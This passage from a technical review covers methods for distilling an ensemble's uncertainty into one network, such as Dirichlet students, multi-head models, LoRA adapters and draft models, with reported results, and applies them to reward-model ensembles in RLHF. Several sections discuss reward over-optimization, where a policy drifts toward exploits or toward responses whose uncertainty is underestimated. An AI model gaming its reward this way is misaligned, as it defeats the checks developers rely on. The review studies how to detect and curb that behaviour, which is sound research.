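The sum in the denominator measures disagreement and is zero when all members agree, so $\beta_0$ is large when they nearly agree and small when they differ. Adding 1 keeps the parameters in a range where the gradients are stable. The student then minimizes the KL divergence from its own distribution to the proxy, the reverse of the direction implicit in the likelihood. In this direction, the correct answer keeps its influence as the number of answers grows.

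Training with the original loss did not begin to converge on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, or on English-German translation with a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens. With the proxy, it converged on both. Ryabinin and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates using the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. Chance is 50 percent. When the unfamiliar inputs were French sentences, the AUROC was 73.6 percent for the disagreement among the ten translation models and 60.1 percent for the student's epistemic uncertainty. It was only 15.6 percent for the entropy of a student that had learned only the ensemble's average, so this student was usually more certain about French than about English.

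On ImageNet-O, a hard set of unfamiliar photographs, the ensemble's disagreement scored 62.7 percent. Proxy distributions computed directly from the ensemble's predictions did equally well, at 62.9, but the student trained on proxies reached only 53.2. The Dirichlet approximation therefore did little harm on these photographs, but the student had not learned how the ensemble behaves on images unlike those in its transfer set.

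### One head per member

Tran, Veeling and colleagues (2020), in *Hydra*, make no assumption about the shape of the members' distribution. Their student has one large body, which turns the input into features, and a small head for each member. Head $m$ learns to imitate member $m$, by minimizing

$$\frac1M\sum_m\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{(m)}\,\|\,p^{(m)}\big),$$

where $p^{(m)}$ is the head's prediction. Because the student provides $M$ separate outputs, developers can apply any rule for combining them, including the minimum and the exact entropic formula.

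Training starts with a single head that learns the ensemble's average prediction. Once it converges, the researchers copy it $M-1$ times and train each head on its own ensemble member. The heads are identical at the start of this second phase, so they learn all their disagreement during it.

A distilled network may learn very little of its ensemble's spread. With 50 members trained on CIFAR-10, the average mutual information on test images, a measure of disagreement among members, was 0.1055 for the ensemble, 0.0280 for a Dirichlet student and 0.0074 for Hydra, or 7 percent of the ensemble's value. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the ensemble's members hardly disagreed (0.00001). Hydra's value was close (0.00002), but the Dirichlet student's was much too high (0.1158). Hydra's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.9 percent, compared with 92.3 for the ensemble and 89.3 for a student trained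 on the ensemble's average prediction.

The heads also add computation. In the CIFAR-10 version, each head had its own copy of the network's last block of layers, so Hydra needed 13 percent of the ensemble's computation, or 6.7 times that of a single network. With five heads, the same design would need about 1.5 times the computation of a single network.

### Distilling a single score

A reward is a single number rather than a list of probabilities, so a Dirichlet student cannot represent it. Lindqvist, Olmin and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation*, generalize the method to cover such cases. Let $z_m$ be whatever numbers member $m$ outputs for an input $x$. The student predicts the parameters of a distribution $v$ over those numbers and minimizes

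$$-\frac1M\sum_m\ln v\big(z_m;\,g(x)\big),$$

where $g(x)$ is the student's output. The Dirichlet method is the case where $z_m$ is a set of probabilities. For classification, Lindqvist and colleagues instead fit a Gaussian to the logits, which can take any value, and suggest this as an alternative to temperature annealing.

In regression, each member often predicts a mean and the variance of the noise in the data. The aleatoric part of the ensemble's uncertainty is the average of these noise variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of the members' means. *Simple Regularisation for Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Distillation* (2022) aims to keep both parts. *Bayesian Dark Knowledge* (2015) trained a student to output a mean and a single variance that combines them.

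The members of most reward ensembles output only a score $r_m$. A Gaussian student then predicts a mean $\mu$ and a variance $s^2$ for each response, and apart from a constant its loss is

$$L=\frac1M\sum_m\Big[\frac{(r_m-\mu)^2}{2s^2}+\frac12\ln s^2\Big]=\frac12\Big[\frac{D+(\bar r-\mu)^2}{s^2}+\ln s^2\Big],$$

where $\bar r$ and $D$ are the mean and variance of the members' scores. For any $s^2$, the best $\mu$ is $\bar r$. Setting the derivative with respect to $s^2$ to zero then gives $s^2=D$. A student that reaches this minimum outputs exactly what the variance penalty needs.

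A real student's mean will not match the ensemble's everywhere. If it is off by $\delta$, the variance that minimizes the loss is $D+\delta^2$, which mixes the ensemble's disagreement $D$ with the student's own error. With $D=0.04$ and an error of 0.3, the student would learn a variance of 0.13, more than three times the true disagreement. Training a separate output to predict $D$ directly avoids this. The variance also needs a lower limit, because where the members agree exactly, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the student's variance $s^2$ approaches zero.

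Lindqvist and colleagues tested their regression student on five small data sets with ensembles of ten. Its predictions were nearly as accurate as the ensemble's. The typical error rose from 8.08 to 8.64 for concrete strength and stayed at 0.65 for wine quality. The test data had a lower likelihood under the student than under the ensemble on all five sets, and on four of them the student's uncertainty was worse at identifying the largest errors, although the confidence intervals mostly overlapped.

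One variance per response also leaves out how the members' scores for different responses move together. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, describe a way to keep this. Their student outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a list of $q$ numbers $\Phi(x)$, and models member $m$ as

$$f_m(x)=\mu(x)+\Phi(x)\cdot z_m ,$$

where $z_m$ is a list of $q$ standard Gaussian numbers that stays the same for that member on every input. Training alternates between estimating each member's $z_m$ and adjusting the network. The variance at $x$ is $\|\Phi(x)\|^2$, and the variance of the gap between two inputs $x$ and $x'$ is $\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|^2$.

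For rewards, the gap between two responses' scores is often what matters. Suppose the members differ only in a constant offset on a prompt, so that with $q=1$ every response to it has $\Phi=2$. Each score then has a variance of 4, but the gap between any two has a variance of 0. A student that outputs only a variance for each score could not represent this, and treating the scores as independent would give the gap a variance of 8. The method could therefore supply the correlations between errors that Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan's theorem on safe policy changes requires, although Park and colleagues did not test it on reward models.

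Park and colleagues checked how often the true value fell inside each method's 95 percent interval on six regression data sets. For Boston house prices, the rate was 96.1 percent for the teacher, 92.4 percent for their student and 90.0 percent for Hydra. For concrete, the rates were 95.2, 92.9 and 91.0 percent. On the other four sets, Hydra was within about 2 points of the teacher, and their student was closer still. They argue that small networks vary less than large ones and that sharing weights reduces the variation further, so students with one output per member tend to be overconfident.

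Their student also came close to the ensemble's accuracy in classification. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, it reached 79.7 percent, compared with 81.4 for the ensemble, 77.4 for Hydra and 67.6 for a Dirichlet student with proxy targets.

### Choosing the transfer set

Researchers often reuse the members' training data as the transfer set, which teaches the student little about how the members disagree. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021) point out in *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* that large networks make almost no errors on their training data, so the members' predictions there are nearly identical. A student that copies those predictions perfectly learns that the ensemble always agrees, and the loss does not directly constrain the student's spread on other inputs.

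Malinin and colleagues illustrated this with an artificial data set of points in three spiral arms. A student distilled from an ensemble of 100 small networks reproduced the ensemble's uncertainty near the points, but farther away it had patches of low epistemic uncertainty where the ensemble members' predictions differed. The researchers then added a ring of distant points, with the ensemble's predictions for them, to the transfer set. After this change, the student's epistemic uncertainty was also high far from the data, and its error rate rose only from 12.47 to 12.50 percent.

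Park and colleagues explain the effect with a bound. If the ensemble's and the student's distributions both change smoothly with the input, the student's error at any input is at most its error at the nearest transfer input plus an amount proportional to the distance between the two inputs. They recommend a transfer set that resembles the inputs the student will receive, such as held-out data on which the members did not train.

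Nam and colleagues instead alter the training images until the members disagree. For each image $x$, they pick a random member $r$ and draw a list $w$ of random numbers between −1 and 1, one for each answer. They then move the image a small step $\eta$ in the direction that changes the weighted sum of that member's probabilities fastest:

$$\tilde x=x+\eta\,\frac{\nabla_x\big(w\cdot p_r(x)\big)}{\big\|\nabla_x\big(w\cdot p_r(x)\big)\big\|},$$

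where $p_r$ is the member's prediction, softened by a temperature. The same change shifts different members' predictions in different directions, and the student learns all of them. Random noise did not increase the disagreement. Changes designed to cause wrong answers made the student worse than no changes at all, so the altered images have to bring out disagreement without ruining the members' accuracy.

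The student in these experiments was a BatchEnsemble, a set of subnetworks that share most of their weights. With four teachers trained on CIFAR-100, the student reached 80.5 percent accuracy with ordinary one-to-one distillation and 81.9 percent with distillation on altered images, close to the teacher ensemble's 82.5 percent. Judged by the likelihood of the test labels, the first student was equivalent to an ensemble of 1.6 independent networks and the second to one of 3.3. On CIFAR-10, accuracy hardly changed, but a version that alters images more when predictions are confident raised the equivalent number of networks from 2.0 to 2.5.

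Nam and colleagues tested the students on unfamiliar inputs, using photographs of house numbers. The average entropy of the CIFAR-100 student's predictions was 2.07 nats, almost the same as the ensemble's 2.09. This entropy measures total uncertainty, so it does not show how much of the ensemble members' disagreement the student retained on those photographs.

They also compared their method with Ensemble Distribution Distillation on CIFAR-10. With four teachers, their student reached 94.0 percent accuracy and the Dirichlet student 92.1. With eight, they reached 94.2 and 93.1, and with 32 the Dirichlet student still reached only 93.5. Each figure comes from one run, and the two students differed in architecture as well as transfer data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of altering the images. A BatchEnsemble needs a forward pass for each subnetwork, so it saves memory but little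 computation.

Text consists of separate words, so developers cannot adjust it in tiny steps as they can the pixels of an image. However, a reward ensemble can score any response without a human rater. A transfer set could therefore include responses from several stages of a policy's training, with extra weight on those whose scores vary widely across the ensemble's members. The student would need new examples as the policy changes.

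### Creating disagreement inside the student

Some ensembles are too confident on their training data for a Dirichlet student to learn from them. Fathullah and Gales (2022) report this problem in *Self-Distribution Distillation*, where the ordinary method was unstable with their CIFAR-100 network. Their alternative needs no separate ensemble. During training, they multiply the features entering the network's last layer by random noise several times, which gives several slightly different predictions for each image. They train these predictions on the correct labels and use them as the teacher. The student is the same layer without noise, which they train to output a Dirichlet distribution that fits the noisy predictions.

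The finished network is the same size as an ordinary one and takes 2.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 11.5 for an ensemble of five. The method saves the compute needed to train an ensemble as well as to run one. But its spread reflects how sensitive one network's last layer is to noise, not how much separate training runs disagree. If a reward model were trained this way, its spread could not show that another pretraining run would have led to a different score.

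If training compute matters less, developers can train several of these networks and distill them into one. Fathullah and Gales did this with five. These networks are easier to distill because each already outputs a Dirichlet distribution instead of a nearly certain prediction.

### Accuracy and detection compared with the teacher

Each cell in the table gives the accuracy followed by the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images, both in percent. Detection is based on total uncertainty for single networks and students trained on the ensemble's average, and on epistemic uncertainty for ensembles and the other students. In the rows from Malinin and colleagues, the unfamiliar images are photographs of scenes. They come from ImageNet-O in the row from Ryabinin and colleagues and are pictures of house numbers in the other rows.

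| Method and training data | Single network | Ensemble | Student of the average | Student of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet, CIFAR-10 (Malinin and colleagues) | 92.0 / 91.3 | 93.8 / 94.4 | 93.3 / 89.0 | 92.7 / 92.2 |
| The same with extra transfer images | 92.0 / 91.3 | 93.8 / 94.4 | 93.3 / 88.6 | 93.1 / 93.8 |
| Dirichlet, CIFAR-100 (Malinin and colleagues) | 69.6 / 75.6 | 73.7 / 88.4 | 72.0 / 73.8 | 72.1 / 83.8 |
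| The same with extra transfer images | 69.6 / 75.6 | 73.7 / 88.4 | 71.8 / 80.6 | 72.0 / 86.5 |
| Proxy Dirichlet, ImageNet (Ryabinin and colleagues) | 75.9 / 50.7 | 79.0 / 62.7 | 77.0 / 48.4 | 77.1 / 53.2 |
| Self-distribution, CIFAR-100 (Fathullah and Gales) | 74.6 / 81.8 | 79.3 / 85.0 | 77.9 / 79.8 | 75.7 / 81.2 |
| Five self-distribution networks distilled into one | 74.6 / 81.8 | 79.7 / 85.1 | not tested | 77.7 / 87.6 |
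| Dirichlet, CIFAR-10 (Wang and colleagues) | 91.8 / 89.4 | 93.5 / 90.0 | 92.2 / 91.1 | 91.1 / 90.9 |
| Probability intervals, CIFAR-10 (Wang and colleagues) | 91.8 / 89.4 | 93.5 / 90.0 | 92.2 / 91.1 | 92.2 / 93.6 |

A student that learns the ensemble's spread usually loses little accuracy compared with one that learns the average, and its gain in detection is larger but less consistent. In experiments by Malinin and colleagues, students of the average were more accurate than single networks but mostly worse at detecting unfamiliar images, and the Dirichlet students recovered much of the difference. On CIFAR-100, extra transfer images raised the AUROC of the student of the average by nearly 7 points, so part of its weakness at detection came from the data rather than the loss.

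In the retest by Wang and colleagues, however, the Dirichlet method did no better at detection than the student trained on the ensemble's average. Their own student predicts an interval for each answer, from the lowest to the highest probability that any ensemble member gives it. It detected the house numbers better than the ensemble it was distilled from and ran in about a fifth of the time. A similar student could learn to predict the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models.

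Epistemic uncertainty may also matter less in these tests than it would for human preferences. Image sets like CIFAR-10 have few ambiguous labels, so an uncertain prediction is a sign of an unfamiliar image. On three other sets, made up of altered or unusual ImageNet photographs, the entropy of the student of the average was slightly better at detecting them than either of the proxy student's uncertainty measures. Malinin and colleagues expect separating the two kinds of uncertainty to be more useful on noisier tasks. Preference comparison is one such task, since people often disagree about which of two responses is better.

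AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so a student can have a high AUROC without being a faithful copy of its teacher. If a student doubled every variance, its AUROC would stay the same, but the penalty on each reward would double. The interval student and the distilled self-distribution student beat their teachers at detection, which a perfect copy could not do.

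## Distilling uncertainty into language models and reward models

Most of the students described so far classify images. Three newer methods distill uncertainty from language models with billions of parameters, where each forward pass takes far more compute. Training several separate models of that size is rarely practical, so the teachers are usually variations of a single model. Researchers vary its prompt, its weights or its chain of reasoning, and this choice determines the kind of disagreement a student can learn.

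### Evidential students for text classification

*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) uses Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to sort short texts into categories. One teacher is a weighted average of the model's answers to 10 to 20 wordings of the same question. The other uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. This teacher draws 10,000 versions of the matrices from a Gaussian distribution around the trained ones (the Laplace approximation).

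Each student is the same 7-billion-parameter model with its own LoRA matrices. The softmax student outputs one probability per category and learns only the average of the teacher's predictions. The Dirichlet student learns the spread of those predictions, using the same likelihood loss as Ensemble Distribution Distillation. Both students need only one pass per input. The prompt teacher took 4,336 seconds to classify 5,000 Amazon reviews, and the Dirichlet student took 252 seconds. Across four data sets, the speed-up ranged from 11-fold to 36-fold.

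The two students' accuracies were within a percentage point of each other on every data set. The table shows their calibration error in percent, which is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

| Data set | Prompt teacher | Dirichlet student | Softmax student | Laplace teacher | Dirichlet student | Softmax student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
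| Movie reviews (SST2) | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| YouTube comments | 3.1 | 9.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Yahoo questions | 19.4 | 4.2 | 12.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The Dirichlet student was better calibrated on three of the four data sets with the prompt teacher, but on only one with the Laplace teacher, and some of the differences are no larger than the variation between seeds. It assigned higher likelihood to the correct labels on three data sets with the prompt teacher and on two with the Laplace teacher. Both students sometimes performed better than their teacher, which imitation alone cannot explain. Nemani and colleagues suggest that early stopping helped, since they used the true labels to decide when to stop training.

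None of these scores measures whether the student learned the teacher's disagreement. In another experiment with the Laplace teacher, the researchers gave every text the same total $\alpha_0$, so the student could not assign more evidence to one text than to another. Its calibration error fell from 1.9 to 0.3 percent on movie reviews and from 2.1 to 1.8 percent on YouTube comments, although each new figure comes from one run. A student can evidently be well calibrated without an estimate of epistemic uncertainty that varies between inputs.

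In a more informative test, models trained on Amazon reviews classified unfamiliar text from the other data sets. When epistemic uncertainty was used to detect movie reviews, the Dirichlet student had an AUROC of 82 percent, compared with 47 percent for the prompt teacher. For YouTube comments, the figures were 90 and 89 percent. But on those comments, the student's epistemic uncertainty averaged 0.03 nats, against the teacher's 0.08, while its aleatoric uncertainty averaged 0.57, against 0.17. Most of the student's uncertainty on this unfamiliar text was therefore attributed to noise in the data. The student is good enough for a drift alarm based on total uncertainty, but a penalty based on its epistemic uncertainty would be less than half as large as one based on the teacher's.

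The student's output formula also caps its epistemic uncertainty. Each $\alpha_k=1+\ln(1+e^{z_k})$ is always above 1, so with two categories the widest distribution the student can approach is the uniform one, whose epistemic uncertainty is 0.19 nats. An ensemble split between 0.01 and 0.99, as in the earlier example, has 0.64 nats.

### Does an ensemble teacher fix evidential learning?

Evidential learning originally had no teacher. A single network trained on ordinary labels to output a Dirichlet distribution, and its developers hoped that $\alpha_0$ would be high where there was plenty of data and low elsewhere. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, show that for a wide class of training objectives this hope is unfounded. These objectives pull the prediction for an example with label $y$ towards a Dirichlet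 distribution that has $1+1/\lambda$ for answer $y$ and 1 for every other answer, where $\lambda$ is a regularization strength that the developer picks. Averaged over the labels that occur for an input $x$, the best fit is

$$\alpha_k=1+\frac{p(k\mid x)}{\lambda}.$$

This formula does not include the size of the training set. If two answers are equally likely, $\lambda=0.1$ gives $\alpha=(6,6)$ and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.04 nats, and $\lambda=0.01$ gives about 0.005 nats, regardless of how many examples the model was trained on. In the paper's experiments, epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant as the training set grew, even though accuracy improved.

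Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose comparing uncertainty estimates with the spread of predictions from networks trained on many new training sets of the same size. They approximated this spread with 100 resampled training sets on a simple two-label problem. The evidential networks' confidence bands differed substantially from it, especially where there was no data, and their width depended on $\lambda$. They conclude that the uncertainty values have only a relative meaning, so the values can help to detect unfamiliar inputs but are a poor basis for setting the size of a reward penalty.

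*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which models how people click on search results, treats evidential learning as a heuristic that can give a useful proxy for uncertainty if regularization and early stopping keep the learned distribution from collapsing to a point.

Distillation replaces the artificial target with the predictions of several models. If more data makes those models agree, the spread the student has to learn shrinks, which is why Shen and colleagues recommend distillation. They trained image classifiers on random subsets of the data and distilled them into one Dirichlet network. This student and one trained with Ensemble Distribution Distillation both detected unfamiliar and misclassified images better than networks trained on labels alone, most clearly on CIFAR-100. They report that their student's epistemic uncertainty no longer had the flaw, but the method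 requires training all the classifiers.

An ensemble teacher therefore avoids the main criticism, but only if its disagreement reflects a lack of data. The prompt teacher's disagreement reflects sensitivity to wording, which more training data may not remove. The Laplace teacher comes closer to meeting this condition because its Gaussian distribution narrows as data accumulates, though it covers only models close to the one produced by a single training run. Nemani and colleagues did not vary the amount of training data, so nobody knows whether their students' epistemic uncertainty would fall with more data, as it should. Even with a good teacher, a student can also learn the wrong spread.

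### Distilling an averaged prediction

*Dist2ill* (Zhao, Tsang and colleagues, 2026) does not represent the spread. The method first appeared in 2025 and has one version for multiple-choice questions and another for free-form answers.

In the multiple-choice version, the teacher is Llama-3.1-8B with a learned probability distribution over its LoRA weights. The researchers draw several sets of weights for each question, average the resulting predictions, and train a student to minimize the KL divergence from that average to its own prediction. The student needs one pass instead of the teacher's ten. Its calibration error was lower than that of every other single-pass method on all six sets of commonsense questions, and lower than the teacher's on five of them. On physics questions far from its training data, its calibration error was higher than the teacher's (15.7 percent versus 12.8), but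 on chemistry questions it was lower (13.7 percent versus 16.7).

Averaging the ensemble's predictions discards the separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty, so the entropy of any student trained on the average reflects only total uncertainty.

The free-form version samples many answers to each mathematics problem from a Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters, without varying the model's weights. The share of samples that reach each final answer becomes that answer's target probability. The model then learns to write out the most frequent answers, with reasoning, in a single response, while a small extra network assigns probabilities to them and to "others". To justify the target probabilities, Zhao and colleagues tested eight language models on 10,000 problems and found that most had a calibration error below 10 percent once there were enough samples.

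The savings here are smaller because the student's response contains several solutions. On the MATH-500 problems, the 4-billion-parameter student wrote 1,013 tokens on average, compared with 754 for one ordinary solution and 2,057 for three. Its calibration error was 9.0 percent, compared with 3.2 percent for sampling 100 solutions from the original model and 16.4 percent for treating a single solution as certain. The student also solved slightly fewer problems. One of its top three answers was correct 79.8 percent of the time, compared with 83.6 percent for a single ordinary solution.

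Losing the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty does little harm in mathematics, where a problem has one right answer and scattered answers nearly always reflect a gap in the model's knowledge. The loss matters more for human preferences, because a reward model trained this way would assign the same uncertainty to a matter of taste as to a response unlike anything in its training data.

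### Small models as stand-ins for a large one

A small "draft" model can help a large language model generate text faster by proposing the next few tokens, which the large model checks in one pass. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (Park, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) uses several such draft models to estimate the large model's epistemic uncertainty at each token.

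Suppose one could sample $M$ plausible versions of the large model, with predictions $p_m$ and average $\bar p$. The mutual information defined earlier is equal to the average divergence of the versions from their mean,

$$I=\frac1M\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p).$$

The method replaces the versions $p_m$ with $K$ drafts $q_k$, whose average is $\bar q$. Writing $\ln(q_k/\bar p)$ as $\ln(q_k/\bar q)+\ln(\bar q/\bar p)$ and averaging over the drafts splits the estimate exactly into two parts:

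$$\frac1K\sum_k \mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k \mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,\bar q)}_{\text{variance: drafts against each other}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{bias: drafts against the large model}}$$

The researchers distill the large model's average prediction, $\bar p$, into another network of the same size, which can then compute it in one pass. They add fresh random noise to the teacher's weights at each training step, and the student that best fits all the noisy versions predicts their average.

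The split is exact, but the step before it is an assumption that can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose every version of the large model gives a token a probability of 0.9 and every draft model gives it 0.7. The true epistemic uncertainty is 0, but the estimate is 0.15 nats, all of it from the bias term, because the draft models are worse than the large one. If instead half the versions give 0.99 and half give 0.01, while every draft model has learned their average of 0.5, the true value is 0.64 nats but the estimate is 0.

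Park, Yeom and colleagues tried to prevent the drafts from all learning the average by training them on different parts of the data. With 3-billion-parameter drafts for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school mathematics, the root-mean-square error of the estimated uncertainty was 0.204, compared with 0.327 for untrained drafts and 0.317 for drafts that differed only in their starting weights. Varying the data therefore made the estimates' size more accurate, but it hardly affected their order. The rank correlation with the reference uncertainty was 0.917 with varied data, 0.916 with varied starting weights and 0.878 without training. With 1-billion-parameter drafts, the error was 0.444 and the rank correlation 0.895.

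These correlations are high partly because the researchers measured them against the disagreement among three copies of the 8-billion-parameter model with random noise added to the weights, not the disagreement among separate training runs. Training the drafts did not improve detection of wrong answers. The AUROC was 78.4 percent with trained drafts, 78.5 with untrained ones and 78.2 with three noisy passes of the large model.

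The amount of computation depends on the size of the drafts. Three passes of the large model process 24 billion parameters per token. Six drafts of 1 billion parameters plus one large pass process 14 billion, or 58 percent as many. Six drafts of 3 billion plus one large pass process 26 billion, slightly more than the three large passes they are meant to replace. The paper also gives a relative compute figure of 75 percent for the larger drafts, which matches the six drafts without the large pass.

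The idea carries over to rewards, where squared differences take the place of divergences. If $K$ small reward models give a response the scores $s_k$, with mean $\bar s$, and $\bar r$ is the average score of a large ensemble, then

$$\frac1K\sum_k(s_k-\bar r)^2=\frac1K\sum_k(s_k-\bar s)^2+(\bar s-\bar r)^2 .$$

The last term would flag responses that large reward models score highly and small ones do not. Some of these would be exploits and others would be good responses that a small model cannot recognize as good, so developers would have to find out which kind is more common before penalizing them.

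### The missing experiment on reward models

A literature search found no study that distills a reward ensemble's variance into one reward model and then uses that model during RLHF. Hahami and colleagues argue that RLHF should replace the single reward score with a distribution over rewards, and a distilled student could supply that distribution with the compute of a single model.

Existing work comes close to distilling an ensemble of reward models but does not do it. *RewardUQ* calls ensembles the predominant approach to reward uncertainty and describes alternatives that need less compute, such as reward models that output a mean and a variance. But those models learn the variance from preference data, and it captures noise in the data rather than disagreement between models. For PPO experiments, Banerjee and colleagues put twenty output heads on one Llama model with 1 billion parameters,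 each head a vector of 2,048 weights. They trained the heads directly on about 9,700 human comparisons, not on the outputs of separately trained reward models, so this is an ensemble with shared weights and not a distilled one.

The results from text classification and mathematics are weak evidence about what would happen in RLHF. In all three language-model studies, the test inputs came from fixed data sets or from a model that was not being optimized against the uncertainty estimate. In RLHF, training pushes the policy toward responses on which the estimate is too low.

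### A test under optimization

The size of this effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a student's variance for each response is the ensemble's variance plus a random error $\varepsilon$, which is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $s$ on the starting policy's responses and unrelated to anything else. The reward is the mean minus $\lambda$ times the student's variance. The best policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$, which includes a factor $e^{-\lambda\varepsilon/\beta}$. This factor shifts the average error to

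$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\varepsilon]=-\frac{\lambda s^2}{\beta}.$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, $\beta=0.1$ and $s=0.2$, the student's variance estimate is unbiased before optimization but too low by 0.2 on average afterward. If the ensemble's variance on responses after optimization is 0.4, the student's estimate averages half of that. Doubling $s$ quadruples the shift. A check on held-out responses from the starting policy would miss the problem because the average error there is zero.

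A proper test would therefore train a policy against the student and keep the full ensemble out of training. At several points in the run, the ensemble would score a sample of the policy's latest responses, and the researchers would compare its variance with the student's, response by response within each prompt. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, a variance penalty kept the ensemble's variance on the policy's responses from growing much, and a penalty based on a good student's variance should do the same. If the ensemble's variance rose while the student's stayed flat, the policy would have found responses whose uncertainty the student underestimates.

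Human raters, or a program where answers are checkable, would also have to judge the sampled responses, because the ensemble's disagreement may be a poor guide to quality even if the student matches it. Among responses with similar average scores, those with a higher predicted variance should turn out worse. The researchers would also need to train two more policies, one against the full ensemble and one against the student's mean alone, since averaging accounted for much of the benefit in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. A first version could use best-of-n, which takes less compute than training policies, and check whether the student's variance falls further below the ensemble's as $n$ grows.

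If the student fails, developers can add the sampled responses and the ensemble's scores to the transfer set and retrain the student. In a run with 102,400 responses, having five members score 1 percent of them adds 5,120 forward passes to the student's 102,400, or about 5 percent. Developers would still have to train the ensemble and store it until the policy is finished, so distillation would save most of the compute used for scoring but none of the compute used to train the members.

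## Ensembles that share or average their weights

Distillation still requires developers to train separate members first. They can avoid much of that computation if the members share most of their weights from the start. They can also train separate reward models and average their weights into a single model. The averaged model gives each response only one score, while members that share weights still give several scores, which can disagree.

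### Several heads on one backbone

An ensemble can put several heads on one pretrained backbone, the large network that turns text into features, as Banerjee and colleagues did with their twenty-headed reward model. If the backbone produces 4,096 features $z$, a linear head is a list $\theta$ of 4,096 weights, and its score is $\theta\cdot z$. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the backbone has $M$ weights and each head has $L$, then $k$ separate models have $k(M+L)$ weights, while $k$ heads on one backbone have $M+kL$. Five separate models of 7 billion parameters each have 35 billion weights in total, while five linear heads on one backbone of that size have 7 billion plus about 20,000. The backbone accounts for nearly all the computation and runs once per response, so memory and computation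 stay close to those of a single model.

Heads can disagree only about how much each feature counts. If the backbone maps a good response and an exploit to the same features, each head scores them equally.

How the heads learn determines where they disagree. On a preference pair with features $z^+$ and $z^-$, the loss of a linear head is $-\ln\sigma(\theta\cdot(z^+-z^-))$, and its gradient is a multiple of $z^+-z^-$. If the backbone is fixed, plain gradient descent therefore moves a head only along feature differences that occur in the training pairs. Training pulls all the heads towards the same weights along these directions. In directions where no training pair differs, each head keeps its random starting weights, so the heads disagree about responses whose features vary there. This disagreement is useful, but ordinary weight decay would erase it by shrinking all the weights towards zero.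 The head ensemble in *RewardUQ* instead penalizes each head's squared distance from its own random starting weights, which keeps the heads apart where the data does not determine their weights.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained three linear heads jointly with a shared backbone and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. The policy and the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, and a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold score. When the policy trained against a single reward model for 15 epochs of PPO, the gold score rose and then fell. Three heads reduced this over-optimization about as well as three separate reward models. The separate models trained for three epochs each and the three-headed model trained for one, so the three-headed model needed roughly a ninth of the training computation.

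The main comparison did not include the average of the three heads, so the benefit may have come from combining scores rather than from pessimism. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that about three heads may be enough and more could add noise instead of useful variety.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), described earlier, lets each member change the backbone slightly by adding the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix $W$:

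$$W'=W+BA .$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Together they have 65,536 weights, or 0.4 percent as many as $W$. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) uses typical settings, with five adapters of rank 8 on the query and value matrices of every attention layer. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and matrices of this size, the five adapters add 21 million weights. These take up 42 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the backbone.

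Adapters save memory but little computation. An adapter in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, so each ensemble member needs its own pass through the network. *RewardUQ* tested reward models with up to 32 billion parameters, but tested adapters and run-time dropout only on models with up to 4 billion because these methods need more computation.

Developers can avoid the repeated passes by putting adapters only at the end of the network. *POETS* gives each policy in its ensemble its own adapter on the final layer, so the rest of the model runs once for all members. With 16 members and an 8-billion-parameter model, peak memory rose by 16.8 percent and the time per training round by 7.7 percent. The increase in time was this small partly because only one randomly chosen member writes each response. The training step, which involves all members, took 26 percent longer. According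 to the paper, sharing so much of the network may make the uncertainty estimates worse than those of a standard ensemble.

Zhang and colleagues compared three-member ensembles of linear heads to three-member ensembles of adapters, both built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Adapters alone performed poorly because the backbone had never learned to predict rewards, so the researchers first trained the whole backbone with three heads on one set of preferences, then trained the adapters and heads on another. In best-of-n sampling with 50 to 200 samples, the adapters did as well as three separate reward models and better than linear heads, according to a GPT-4 judge.

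The adapters also did best in PPO, where the researchers could not load three separate models at once. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions, the resulting policy scored 4.35 ± 0.12 out of 10, compared with 4.20 ± 0.10 for linear heads, a difference that could be due to chance. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average score worked about as well as using the average alone, so the experiments show a benefit from having several members but not from penalizing their disagreement.

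### Dropout left on at run time

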